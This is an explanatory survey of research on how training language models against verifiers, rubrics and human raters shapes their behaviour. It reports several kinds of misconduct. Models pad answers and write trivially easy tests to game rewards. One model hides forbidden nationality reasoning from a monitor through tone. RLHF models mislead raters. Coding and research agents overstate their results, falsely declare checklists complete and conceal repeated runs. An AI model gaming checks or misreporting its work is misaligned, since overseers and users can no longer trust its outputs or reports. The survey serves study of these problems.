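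Some arguments remain harder to translate than others. *Translating Informal Proofs into Formal Proofs Using a Chain of States* (2025) gives the example of "without loss of generality", which mathematicians write when they prove one case and leave similar ones to the reader. The paper proposes ordinary-language proofs that are "Lean-friendly", which give more detail and use techniques that suit Lean. These would be easier to translate, but if developers trained a solver to write them, the need for checking would again shape how it solves problems.

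A similar problem arises in software. Yu and Martins (2026), in *Diversifying to Verify*, had a language model write four versions of a program for each of 73 tasks. All 292 programs passed their example tests, but a tool for mathematically proving programs correct verified only 154, after two rounds of proof repairs. A rule that rejected unproved programs would discard the other 138, many of which may be correct. Writing several versions helped a little. The tool verified the most provable style on 44 tasks and at least one of the four versions on 49.

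A proof that a computer can check may still be unreadable to a person. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), AI agents wrote all the code and proofs, and no human reviewed them. The researchers accepted the work only because a proof assistant or a verified checker had accepted it. People still had to review the specifications, which define what the proofs must establish. A correct proof of the wrong specification is of little use, and no proof checker can detect that the specification is wrong.

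### Reasoning that others can follow

Most uses of language models have no formal proof checker like Lean, so a person or another model has to judge reasoning written in ordinary language. Researchers disagree about whether the reasoning of more capable models is harder to follow.

Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, gave small models parts of the reasoning from 12 larger models and measured how often the small models could reach the right answer. Across more than 84,000 pieces of reasoning, the reasoning of more accurate models tended to help less, with a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and helpfulness. The most accurate model ranked 11th of the 12 for helpfulness, but one of the next most accurate ranked first. The larger models differ in many ways, so comparing them can't show that training for accuracy made their reasoning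 less helpful.

*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found only a weak and inconsistent link between a model's ability and how much a monitor can learn from its reasoning. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) used a language model to judge whether a person could follow the reasoning and whether it contained everything needed to reach the answer. Several leading models scored high on both, even on hard problems. Training for right answers therefore does not inevitably produce unintelligible text like that from OpenAI's correctness-only model, although a language model acting as judge may overestimate what a person can follow.

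Training a model to reason more briefly can also make its reasoning less clear. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for reaching right answers with less text. On a set of science questions, a combined score for clarity and completeness fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. They then rewarded reasoning that gave more information about the model's output. This recovered 56 percent of the loss and added some text, but kept 80 percent of the saving in length. Accuracy on two other sets of questions stayed the same or improved.

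Developers can also keep the model that writes solutions fixed and train another to judge them reliably, as *Verify to Amplify* (2026) does. *DeepSeekMath-V2*, a 2025 paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, trains a verifier on experts' grades for proofs in ordinary language. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a fundamentally flawed one gets 0, and a basically sound one with small errors or missing details gets 0.5. The half mark distinguishes a gap in the explanation from a failure of the argument, a distinction the OpenAI reward did not make for solutions that scored below average.

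### What the models could not choose

Researchers assigned the problems in all of these experiments, so a prover couldn't swap a difficult problem for an easy one the way a Chilean purchasing officer could avoid an auction. The legibility tax therefore measures the effect on assigned work, and can't show whether a model that chose its own tasks would neglect the valuable ones.

The OpenAI reward also gave the prover little reason to prefer problems that are easy to explain, because it compared each solution only with others to the same problem. If every solution to a hard problem looked unconvincing, the better half could still earn a positive reward. Similarly, an agent would have less reason to avoid auctions if its auditor compared them only with other auctions.

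Developers still choose the problems, and most of these methods need some problems that a program or an expert can grade. In Kung and colleagues' tests, the best system solved only one of the six easier geometry problems and one of the eight harder ones, because olympiad geometry is difficult to express in Lean. If a developer rewarded only proofs that Lean accepts, the model would get almost no reward for geometry, even if its arguments were good.

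## Training language models against rubrics and human raters

Many questions people ask a chatbot, such as what could be causing neck pain after a car accident, have no answer key that a program could use to grade responses. Developers can still train a model on such questions if they have a rubric for each one and a second language model to judge whether a response meets each criterion.

### How a rubric becomes a reward

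The usual reward is the weighted share of the criteria that an answer meets:

R = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Here w is the weight of a criterion, and s is 1 if the verifier judges that the answer meets it and 0 otherwise.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a rubric with 32 criteria for grading answers to a person with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. The table applies four of these criteria to two invented answers.

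| Criterion | Weight | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists urgent warning signs | 10 | met | unmet |
| Avoids stating one certain diagnosis | 9 | met | met |
| States that the pain followed a car accident | 8 | unmet | met |
| Describes whiplash or neck strain as a common injury | 7 | unmet | met |
| Reward | | 19/34 = 0.56 | 24/34 = 0.71 |

The first answer tells the person which symptoms need emergency care. The second leaves this out but gets the higher reward, because restating the accident and describing whiplash are worth more together than the warning. The bullet points in the 1997 billing rules for American doctors had a similar weakness.

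The verifiers in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) had to mark each criterion as met or unmet, and were instructed to mark a criterion with several parts as unmet unless the answer satisfied all of them. An answer that satisfies only some parts therefore gets no credit for that criterion. As in OpenAI's math experiment, training compares each answer with others to the same question, so missing a criterion works as a penalty.

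### A weak verifier and a strong one

Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI wanted to know how much of the improvement in rubric scores is real. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on about 12,500 medical questions and another on about 19,800 science questions. They did this once with a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a stronger and more expensive one, GPT-OSS-120B, keeping everything else the same.

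A panel of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) judged the same answers by the same rubrics but was not used in training. Before training, the weak verifier agreed with the panel's majority on 83 percent of medical criteria and 76 percent of science criteria. The strong verifier agreed on 92 percent in both fields.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers calculated an exploitation rate. They measured what share, by weight, of the criteria the verifier had just started to credit were rejected by all three panel members. If those criteria were worth 100 points and the panel unanimously rejected 39 points' worth, the rate was 39 percent.

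With the weak verifier, the rate rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. With the strong verifier, it stayed between 15 and 21 percent in medicine and between 19 and 28 percent in science, with no upward trend. Two larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed about the same increase under the weak verifier as the original model.

The weak verifier's scores kept rising after the answers had stopped improving. The panel's scores for the medical answers rose from 0.25 to 0.38 and then fell to 0.36. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, the model's score rose from 21 to 29 and then fell to 28, whereas the model trained with the strong verifier reached 32.

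The starting rates look high partly because they count only new credits. A verifier that grades a criterion inconsistently will sometimes credit it by mistake, and many of those mistakes count as new credits. Some of the remaining exploitation under the strong verifier may be the panel's error, because the strong verifier matched human experts about as well as the panel did on a separate set of answers.

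The researchers sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by type of mistake. In 36 percent, the answer met only part of the criterion. In 35 percent, the verifier credited something the answer implied but didn't state. In the other 29 percent, it accepted a related idea or the right general topic in place of the specific claim. The weak verifier made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, in nearly the same proportions.

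The weak verifier encouraged more padding than the strong one. Medical answers became 4.1 times as long with the weak verifier and 2.8 times as long with the strong one, and science answers became 2.4 and 1.6 times as long. The strong verifier could in principle have encouraged more padding, because it gives no credit for a point that the reader has to infer.

### Higher scores for worse answers

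Even the strong verifier didn't make the medical answers better overall. When the three panel models compared answers using the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of questions. When they compared answers without a rubric, they preferred the original model on 78.4 percent. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
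| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Even the judges without a rubric had instructions that somewhat favored the original model. The researchers told them to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. The scale for factual correctness also counted errors, giving the lowest mark for five or more, so an answer nearly three times as long can score lower even if the same share of its claims is wrong.

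That may be much of what happened, because answers that met more of the criteria for including something contained more wrong claims, but not a higher proportion of them. The model hadn't necessarily become more likely to get each claim wrong, though a patient who acts on one of the extra errors is still worse off.

The reversal was also milder on HealthBench. Among 718 questions where both kinds of judging produced a winner, the judges without a rubric preferred the original model on 57 percent. In a comparison of all four training runs, overall quality fell less with the stronger verifiers. In medicine, it fell by 2.26 points with the weak verifier and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 points with the weak verifier and 0.31 with the strong one.

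### Why criteria reward adding things

Rubric writers can list what an answer should contain much more easily than they can list all the ways it could go wrong. In a sample of almost 13,000 criteria, Mahmoud and colleagues found that 90.2 percent of the weight went to the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, and only 8.6 percent went to correctness or the absence of something undesirable.

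Training raised the share of presence criteria that the answers met from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, while the share met for correctness and avoiding faults fell from 51.6 to 49.6 percent. The largest gain was in safety disclaimers, from 26 to 60 percent. A disclaimer such as advice to consult a doctor takes one sentence and suits almost any medical question, much as a normal finding suited almost any examination note.

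But the extra length wasn't all empty, since the trained model included 34 percent of the specific facts that the rubrics asked for, up from 21 percent. The researchers caution that their evidence is correlational, because they didn't train a model on rubrics with a different balance of criteria.

When they put the criteria in the original model's instructions, the panel scored its answers in medicine at 0.75. Without the criteria, the model never scored above 0.38 during training with the weak verifier. The original model could already write most of what the rubric required, but without the criteria it had no information about which points would be graded. Training may therefore have taught it to include more points, which is a sensible strategy when the criteria are hidden, even if the person asking wanted only one piece of advice.

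### Grouping the criteria

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the problem to what rubrics leave out. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* instead attributes it to the weighted sum, which lets an answer make up for missing a critical point by meeting easy criteria.

The researchers first tested this without training anything, by editing a model's answers to 300 medical questions and recalculating the reward on a 100-point scale. Naming a relevant item without analyzing it added 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered the reward by only 0.9 points, less than the 1.1-point change from paraphrasing the answer.

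They then trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, with the usual weighted sum. They measured its coverage of the detailed criteria for each HealthBench question, and its appropriateness on separate criteria that physicians had agreed on and that were not used in training. The appropriateness criteria measure whether an answer gets the decision right for the particular person, for example by stating clearly that they need emergency care. Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

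When one user wrote only "My baby has a fever," the trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. One criterion was that emergency advice should not be so wordy that it could distract the user from seeking care.

The proposed remedy is conjunctive grouping. The researchers had a language model divide each rubric into two to five groups of criteria, and an answer earns a group's weight only if it meets every criterion in that group. Each group also has a failure clause. In the car accident example, the emergency group fails if the answer presents the situation as non-urgent.

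Grouping changes which improvements are worth making. Suppose a group has three criteria, each worth 10 points, and the model becomes 10 percentage points more likely to meet one of them. Under the weighted sum, this is worth 1 point on average. With grouping, it is worth

30 × 0.1 × p₂ × p₃

where p₂ and p₃ are the chances that the answer meets the other two, assuming the three are independent. If both chances are 50 percent, the improvement is worth 0.75 points. If both are 90 percent, it is worth 2.43. The model gains less from adding an isolated fact and more from completing a group.

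| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, with triple weight on critical criteria and none on formatting | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria, grouped word for word | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| One overall score for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Weighted sum plus one criterion for appropriateness | 34.2 | 33.7 |
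| Rewritten groups plus the same criterion | 43.1 | 35.3 |

Grouping the same criteria recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, and rewriting the groups recovered slightly more. Much of the loss remained because the reward still adds up the groups' points. For the car accident, the emergency group is worth 59 of the 233 points, so an answer that fails it and passes everything else still scores 75 percent.

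One overall score for the whole list worked about as well as grouping, so the benefit doesn't depend on strict all-or-nothing rules. Under each of these methods, the model no longer receives a separate reward for each criterion. A single all-or-nothing group recovered as much appropriateness but less coverage. In about two-thirds of cases, all the answers to a question received the same reward, so the model had nothing to learn from them.

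The table also partly supports Mahmoud and colleagues. Adding one criterion for appropriateness to the ordinary weighted sum helped almost as much as grouping, and doing both helped most. That criterion measures nearly the same thing as the physicians' test, so the comparison favors it. But the results suggest that missing criteria and the way criteria are added up both contribute to the problem.

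Limiting the model to shorter answers reduced their average length by 42 percent but left appropriateness at 27.1, so length alone doesn't explain the loss. But the measured loss depends heavily on the judge. It was 28 points with the main judge and 8 with a judge from the same family as the training verifier.

In medicine, a simpler method did better than any of these rewards. The researchers sampled six answers at a time and trained the model to imitate the one that scored highest on their rubrics. Appropriateness rose to 66.3, with about the same coverage as the rewritten groups. Rubrics can evidently pick out good answers, but a model trained to keep raising its score eventually finds other ways to raise it. Imitation also lowered performance elsewhere. A larger model, for example, lost 12 points on a test of graduate-level science.

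The results also varied by task. In creative and practical writing, training with the ordinary weighted sum raised appropriateness by 16 points, and two judges without a rubric almost always preferred the trained model. In science, one of these judges strongly preferred the trained model and the other the original. The researchers don't know why writing improved.

### Dropping criteria at random

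*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) keeps the weighted sum but leaves out a random part of each rubric at every training step. All answers to the same question are scored on the same remaining criteria, so they can still be compared fairly. GPT-4o-mini provided the reward, and a stronger model that costs about 20 times as much checked progress every 20 steps.

Without dropout, an 8-billion-parameter model showed the pattern Mahmoud and colleagues had found. Late in training, its answers contained repeated headers and placeholder lists that satisfied criteria about structure but added little content, and every science answer ran to the length limit. The headers were performative records, since the person asking the question didn't need them.

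Dropping about half of the criteria reduced the decline. The average score from the stronger judge over the last 200 of 600 steps was 30.1 instead of 28.2 on difficult medical questions and 57.4 instead of 50.4 on science questions. Dropping 60 percent of them did slightly worse than dropping none.

It isn't obvious why this works. Random dropout doesn't change the relative value of the criteria on average, so an agent who cared only about the average, like the nurse in the basic model, would behave as before. Yang and colleagues suggest, as an intuition they haven't established, that dropout makes the reward noisier for answers that depend on a single criterion, which slows the model's progress toward shortcuts.

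Duplicate criteria weaken the effect of randomly leaving criteria out. If a rubric states the same requirement three times and each copy has a 50 percent chance of being left out, all three are left out only one time in eight. Dropping similar criteria together raises that to one time in two, and it improved the stronger judge's scores further.

Dropout had little effect on each model's best score during training. The ordinary model peaked at 31.2 in medicine and 67.5 in science, above the average scores late in training with dropout. A developer who stopped ordinary training at its peak would therefore have done better than one who used dropout and kept going. Dropout is most useful to developers who can't tell when to stop.

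Mahmoud and colleagues offer a test that doesn't need an outside judge. They have the model write answers with the rubric in its instructions, then measure how much less likely it would be to write them without the rubric. When that gap stops shrinking, the model has probably stopped learning what the rubric's writers wanted. In all four of their training runs, this signal and the panel's score peaked within 100 steps of each other, while the training reward kept rising until the end or close to it.

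Developers can also look for loopholes before training starts. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses one model to write bad answers that pass a rubric and another to revise the rubric to catch them. One rubric checked only that an answer named Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that also put Paris in Asia got full marks. The repaired rubrics picked the better of two answers 77 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for rubrics that a model wrote directly and 74 percent for the best rival method. Models trained with the repaired rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons.

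### When people give the approval

An earlier paper, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), tested whether training for approval can also mislead human verifiers. It studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for answers that people are likely to approve.

The first task was to answer a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens by choosing one of two options and arguing for it. The researchers used two reward models, one trained on human judgments of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers. The second task was to write a program. The researchers rewarded passing the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had found that people usually checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

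The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes to judge each program. The raters saw outputs for 250 questions per task and didn't know whether each output came from the model before or after training.

| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
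|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. In the first, raters ended up wrong 58.5 percent of the time, which is worse than chance. The trained model's false arguments were more consistent and cited more convincing invented evidence. Its faulty programs often passed every test a rater wrote, and their tangled structure made the mistakes harder to find by reading.

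The raters had a financial reason to avoid unclear verdicts. In the programming task, a rater earned $2 for answering "unsure". A rater who guessed with 75 percent confidence earned $4 if right and $2 if wrong, so guessing never paid less than answering "unsure". Wen and colleagues set these payments to discourage "unsure" answers, and they warn against reading the confidence levels as true probabilities.

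Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and concluded that major bugs had made the training unrealistic and highly prone to reward hacking. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. In a LessWrong post of the same title, they say they don't question the general claim that optimizing for human feedback creates incentives to mislead people. The rubric experiments support a similar claim about AI judges, but they can't show how easily a trained model would fool a person.

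### The control that left raters unsure

Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward that depended only on correctness, then had raters judge answers to 160 of the questions. Few discussions of incentives for legibility mention this control, although it tests what happens when training doesn't reward a model for pleasing a verifier.

After training for correctness, outputs were correct more often, but raters' approval rose only slightly or fell. Raters also accepted wrong outputs much less often than after training for approval. In the reading task, the reward depended only on the chosen option, not the argument for it. The arguments were generally unconvincing, and raters tended to answer "unsure".

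Penalizing unclear verdicts would have counted against this model for its explanations, even though its answers had become more accurate. The study already counted "unsure" as a failure to approve. A developer who looked only at approval could have concluded that training had achieved little.

The raters' complaint was still reasonable. An answer is less useful to someone who can't tell whether it's right, and a penalty would push the model to explain its answers better. But the model could also avoid the penalty by arguing more persuasively, whether or not it was right. A rater with three minutes and a long passage may not be able to tell a clearer explanation from a more persuasive one. OpenAI's math experiment avoided some of this danger by training the verifier to reject persuasive wrong solutions, but with some loss of accuracy (the legibility tax).

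On the programming task, by contrast, raters became more confident and better calibrated. The reward there required a program to pass every available test, about 34 on average. Raters probably improved because the program itself served as evidence. They could run it, and a correct program would pass any valid test they wrote, so they didn't need a separate explanation to trust it.

Both results need replication, especially since Chandna and colleagues found serious faults in the study's code. OpenAI's experiment gives the reading result some independent support, because a model rewarded only for correct answers also became harder for people to check. The programming result suggests that a penalty for unclear verdicts does less harm when the verifier can directly run tests that cover most of what the program has to do.

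## Coding agents: easy tests, defensive code and reports of success

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, runs commands and edits a program over many steps. Tests that cover most of what the program has to do make a good verifier, but the agent often writes some of those tests itself. It also usually writes a summary of its work at the end, and a busy user may read nothing else. The agent therefore supplies much of the evidence that others use to judge it.

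### Correct tests that check almost nothing

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) has Google DeepMind's Gemini 1.5 Flash solve programming problems in two steps. First, Gemini writes ten test cases, each pairing an input with the right output. A language model scores them from 0 to 1 on whether they are valid and correct, ignoring how much of the problem they cover. In the second step, Gemini writes the program, and its reward depends mainly on how many of its own tests the program passes.

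Suppose the problem is to count how often the letters a, e, i, o and u appear in a word. The model can write ten tests with words such as "sky", "myth" and "rhythm", where the right answer is always 0. Every test is correct, and a program that returns 0 for any word passes all of them.

With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests much like these. It received high reward, but its programs did badly on thorough tests not used in training.

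A penalty for unclear verdicts wouldn't help here, because the program passes every test and the verdict is clear. It could even make the tests worse. A judge finds it harder to confirm the right answer for a long, unusual input than for "sky", so marking down tests the judge can't confirm would encourage easy tests.

### Taking away the reward for an easy test

The model learns to write easy tests because ordinary reinforcement learning gives each step credit for rewards that come later. At each step it maximizes the expected value of

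r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the reward for the current step, r₂ is the reward for the next one, and γ is a number up to 1 that discounts later rewards. Suppose thorough tests and easy tests both score 0.9 for correctness, but the program passes 60 percent of the thorough tests and all of the easy ones. Without discounting, thorough tests lead to a total reward of 1.5 and easy tests to 1.9, so training favors the easy tests.

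MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It trains each step only on

r₁ + a₁

where a₁ is an overseer's estimate of how much the step will help with the rest of the task. In the coding experiment, the score for correct tests served as this approval. Both kinds of tests now earn 0.9 in the first step, so the model gains nothing by writing easy ones, even if the overseer has never thought of the trick.

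The researchers ran each method ten times with exactly the same scores. The models trained with MONA earned less measured reward but wrote better programs, according to the separate tests.

MONA protects only against tricks that need more than one step. If easy tests in the example scored 0.95 for correctness because they are easier to get right, MONA would favor them too. A model could also, in a single step, write a program that recognizes each test input and returns the expected answer.

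The experiment shows that this incentive can teach a model to write easy tests, but it doesn't show how often that happens in commercial training. Gemini was already good at such problems, so to leave room for improvement during training, the researchers told it that it was a "bad programmer" who should write an incorrect solution. They believe this instruction affected what the model learned.

### When the record looks clean

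A second experiment in the same paper tested whether a monitor could keep a model's reasoning honest. The model had to decide on loan applications without considering nationality. It first rewrote each application to leave nationality out, and was penalized if a monitor found any mention of it. It then decided from the rewritten text alone. In the artificial data, the applicant's nationality predicted the right decision every time, but their cash flow predicted it only 70 percent of the time.

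Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone. It described an English applicant's finances more negatively than a Welsh applicant's identical finances, and rejected the English applicant. The monitor almost never flagged this. With MONA, nationality didn't affect the decisions.

The experiment shows that a clean record can conceal forbidden reasoning, but the penalty probably didn't cause the concealment. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, so the monitor rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model still conveyed nationality through tone. They think the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before training.

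MONA's main drawback is that a model learns only strategies that the overseer can recognize as good. A model trained with MONA would have had great difficulty finding AlphaGo's Move 37, which at first looked like a blunder to top players. MONA therefore displaces valuable work that the overseer can't appreciate in advance. Farquhar and colleagues intend it for future systems whose plans people can't evaluate. For current systems, they consider the risks limited and recommend more monitoring instead.

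The overseer also has to ignore outcomes. When the researchers based approval on the decision that a fixed copy of the model would make from the rewritten application, the nationality trick came back. In Gujarat, by contrast, auditors who measured the outcome made factories cleaner. That worked because the regulator wanted less pollution, whereas the loan outcomes rewarded a decision that the model was forbidden to make.

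### A fallback that hides a failure

Most programs stop with an error message when something goes wrong, unless the programmer has told them what to do instead. This Python function converts a price from dollars to euros:

```python
def price_in_euros(dollars):
    try:
        rate = fetch_rate("USD", "EUR")
    except Exception:
        rate = 1.0
    return dollars * rate
```

The function gets the exchange rate from an outside service. If the request fails for any reason, the function uses a fallback value of 1.0. If the service is down when the true rate is 0.90, the function converts $100 to €100 instead of €90, and nobody sees an error.

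If the only test checks that the function returns a positive number, the function passes. Without the fallback, it would have stopped with an error and failed the test, and the programmer would have learned that the connection was broken. Like defensive charting, this kind of defensive code protects its author from complaints without necessarily helping the people who depend on the work.

Some fallbacks are sensible. An online shop may prefer to use yesterday's exchange rate and send its staff a warning, because a crash would stop all sales. The fallback in the example is bad because the made-up rate looks just like a real one.

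Training on tests may teach models to write fallbacks like this. In a training environment with no internet access, for example, the exchange rate service is always unreachable, so only the version with the fallback passes. But models also learn from code written by people, who use fallbacks too, and users may prefer programs that keep running. Researchers could test whether training causes the habit by training two copies of a model on the same tasks and giving one copy extra tests that cut off the outside service and require a clear error. If it does, that copy should write fewer hidden fallbacks.

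There is experimental evidence that a verifier can teach a related habit, writing too much code. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), from the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models, describes training a model to build web pages. Judges that looked only at screenshots and source code gave higher scores when the model added styling and script code, so it wrote more and more of it.

The team then built a judge that uses the page. One model plans clicks and other actions, a browser carries them out, and another model scores the result from recordings and the source code. This judge can tell whether the buttons work, so extra code doesn't raise the score by itself. Training with it led to higher test scores without longer code. The team also used it to choose the best of four attempts as training examples for a newer model, whose score on a benchmark graded by people rose from 78 to 84.

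### Reports that oversell the work

In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 essay from Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt describes agents that skip the harder parts of a task, declare it finished and play down the problems. They do this most on large or difficult tasks that a program can't easily check.

In one case, Greenblatt asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a style of code in which several operations can be in progress at once. The agent added new versions of most functions, but the program went on using the old ones. The existing tests passed because they still tested the old code. In its report, the agent presented keeping the old code as a deliberate choice, for "backward compatibility". When Greenblatt asked whether it had done the conversion, it said it hadn't.

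In another case, an agent ran a script to set up some new computers. The script failed with error messages, but the agent reported only that the task was done.

Greenblatt also noticed, with less confidence, that the agents were reluctant to test whether a whole program worked and preferred narrow tests that were likely to pass. This habit is similar to the one in the MONA experiment. Greenblatt guesses that training had associated failed tests with low rewards.

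The attempts to fix these problems were an informal trial of stricter checking. Telling Opus 4.5 to work thoroughly had little effect. A checklist at the end of each task helped somewhat, and a second AI that reviewed the work helped more, but the agent answered the reviewer's criticism with excuses such as time limits that didn't exist. Greenblatt then set up the software so that the agent couldn't stop until it declared the checklist complete. The agent sometimes declared this falsely, much as staff on psychiatric wards signed for checks that nobody had made.

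With the next model, Opus 4.6, a very thorough checklist did more harm than good, because the agent spent too long on unproductive steps. Without one, it still often skipped parts of the task. The best compromise was a shorter checklist with separate checks by another AI, although even this made the work slower and more bloated. The reviewing AI relied too much on what the first agent had written. Agents that cheated sometimes accomplished less than others but looked better to the reviewer.

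*SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) offers more controlled evidence that how a check is built into the work can matter. In one version of the experiment, a verifier chose among an agent's possible actions at each step without changing the agent's general approach much. In another, the agent knew about the verifier and was instructed to propose varied alternatives. It then spent less time on the task but solved fewer problems than an agent with no verifier. The experiment changed the agent's knowledge and instructions together, so it can't show whether knowing about the verifier did any harm. The researchers blame the requirement to produce alternatives, which disrupted the agent as it explored and repaired the code.

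### How far one researcher's experience goes

Greenblatt's essay is one user's detailed account, mostly of two models, and doesn't systematically count how often agents oversold their work. The tasks were also unusual, since many were very difficult and ran for a long time without supervision. Greenblatt expects people who work closely with an agent on ordinary programming to see much less of this behavior. Some users said OpenAI's Codex oversells less but is less competent at loosely specified work. Anthropic's own earlier reports on the two models were also much more favorable than Greenblatt's account.

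Some of the behavior may have technical causes. Opus 4.5 often stopped just before it reached the limit on how much text it could process at once. Opus 4.6 has a limit five times as high and left far fewer tasks badly incomplete, which Greenblatt attributes mostly to the higher limit. A model may also miss a flaw because it isn't capable enough. But in several cases the agent identified the problem as soon as Greenblatt asked about it, so lack of ability can't explain every missed flaw.

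Greenblatt suspects that training rewarded agents for leaving out parts where a failure would be obvious and for not mentioning the omission. If so, harsher penalties for visible failures would make the problem worse unless graders also noticed the missing parts. Greenblatt gives about a 70 percent chance that the behavior would become much rarer within a year on tasks of similar relative difficulty, but considers it very likely to persist on work that even experts struggle to judge.

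### Newer models and a disappointing result

By October 2026, newer models were still overselling their research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI asked Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a new way of training language models. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialized chips and was supposed to match the improvement that human researchers had achieved in a paper it had never seen.

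Fable 5's method didn't improve performance. Sol's achieved 35 percent of the human researchers' improvement on a generous reading, or 15 percent after adjustments, including one for its slower training.

Both models reported better results than this because they had repeated nearly identical training runs, whose scores vary by chance. If scores typically vary by about one point around the average, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above average even if the method has no effect. The models' reasoning showed that they knew the repeats would inflate their scores. Fable 5 wrote that it was repeating runs "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its final report mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them.

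Both reports also overstated how original the methods were. A later model, GPT-6 Astra, got the highest score by partly reconstructing the human researchers' method, which it had probably seen in training. It did not acknowledge the source.

This supports Greenblatt's account with different models and observers, though only on one research problem. It also shows that a numerical score doesn't prevent overselling. The score was easy to compute, but someone had to read the experiment's history to tell whether it reflected a real improvement. Owen and Bye say that a person would need to check all the models' research carefully, which makes the models less useful.

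Newer models can still save people a lot of time when the measure is sound. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), the evaluation group METR randomly assigned people to use Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make the same training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. The study was a small pilot, and it compared two AI models rather than AI with unaided work.

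### Passing the tests and being useful

The gap between passing a check and being useful is easiest to measure in open-source software. Anyone can propose a change, called a pull request, and each project's maintainers decide whether to merge it into the shared code. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark built from past problems in these projects. An AI counts as having solved a problem if its code passes the problem's tests.

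Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes and 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. They approved only 68 percent of the human-written changes. After an adjustment for this inconsistency, they would have merged only about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests.

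On average, an AI's solve rate was about 24 percentage points lower by the maintainers' standard than by the tests. Some of the rejected changes had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke something else in the program or didn't fix the original problem.

These figures describe models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, which had only one attempt. Human contributors normally revise their work after receiving comments, and some of the rejected changes might have needed only small corrections. The figures also don't show that training on tests made the models neglect quality, which may be harder for them to achieve.

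Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI points out that programmers write the tests in a pull request to confirm one particular change, so the tests may fail a different solution that works equally well. But when the maintainers reviewed AI changes that had failed the tests on 27 problems, they found only one problem where the tests had rejected a valid solution.

Epoch AI compared models with people on less tidy work, using tasks from its own office such as designing graphics and planning research. In October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met about 65 percent of the grading criteria on average.

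In the November round, which is more revealing, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard for an Epoch employee on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analyzing a data center. When people graded the work, Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent. The two are roughly tied on Epoch's index of benchmark scores, so the benchmarks evidently don't measure something that matters to an employer.

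On the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which is a reason to be cautious about using a model as the verifier.

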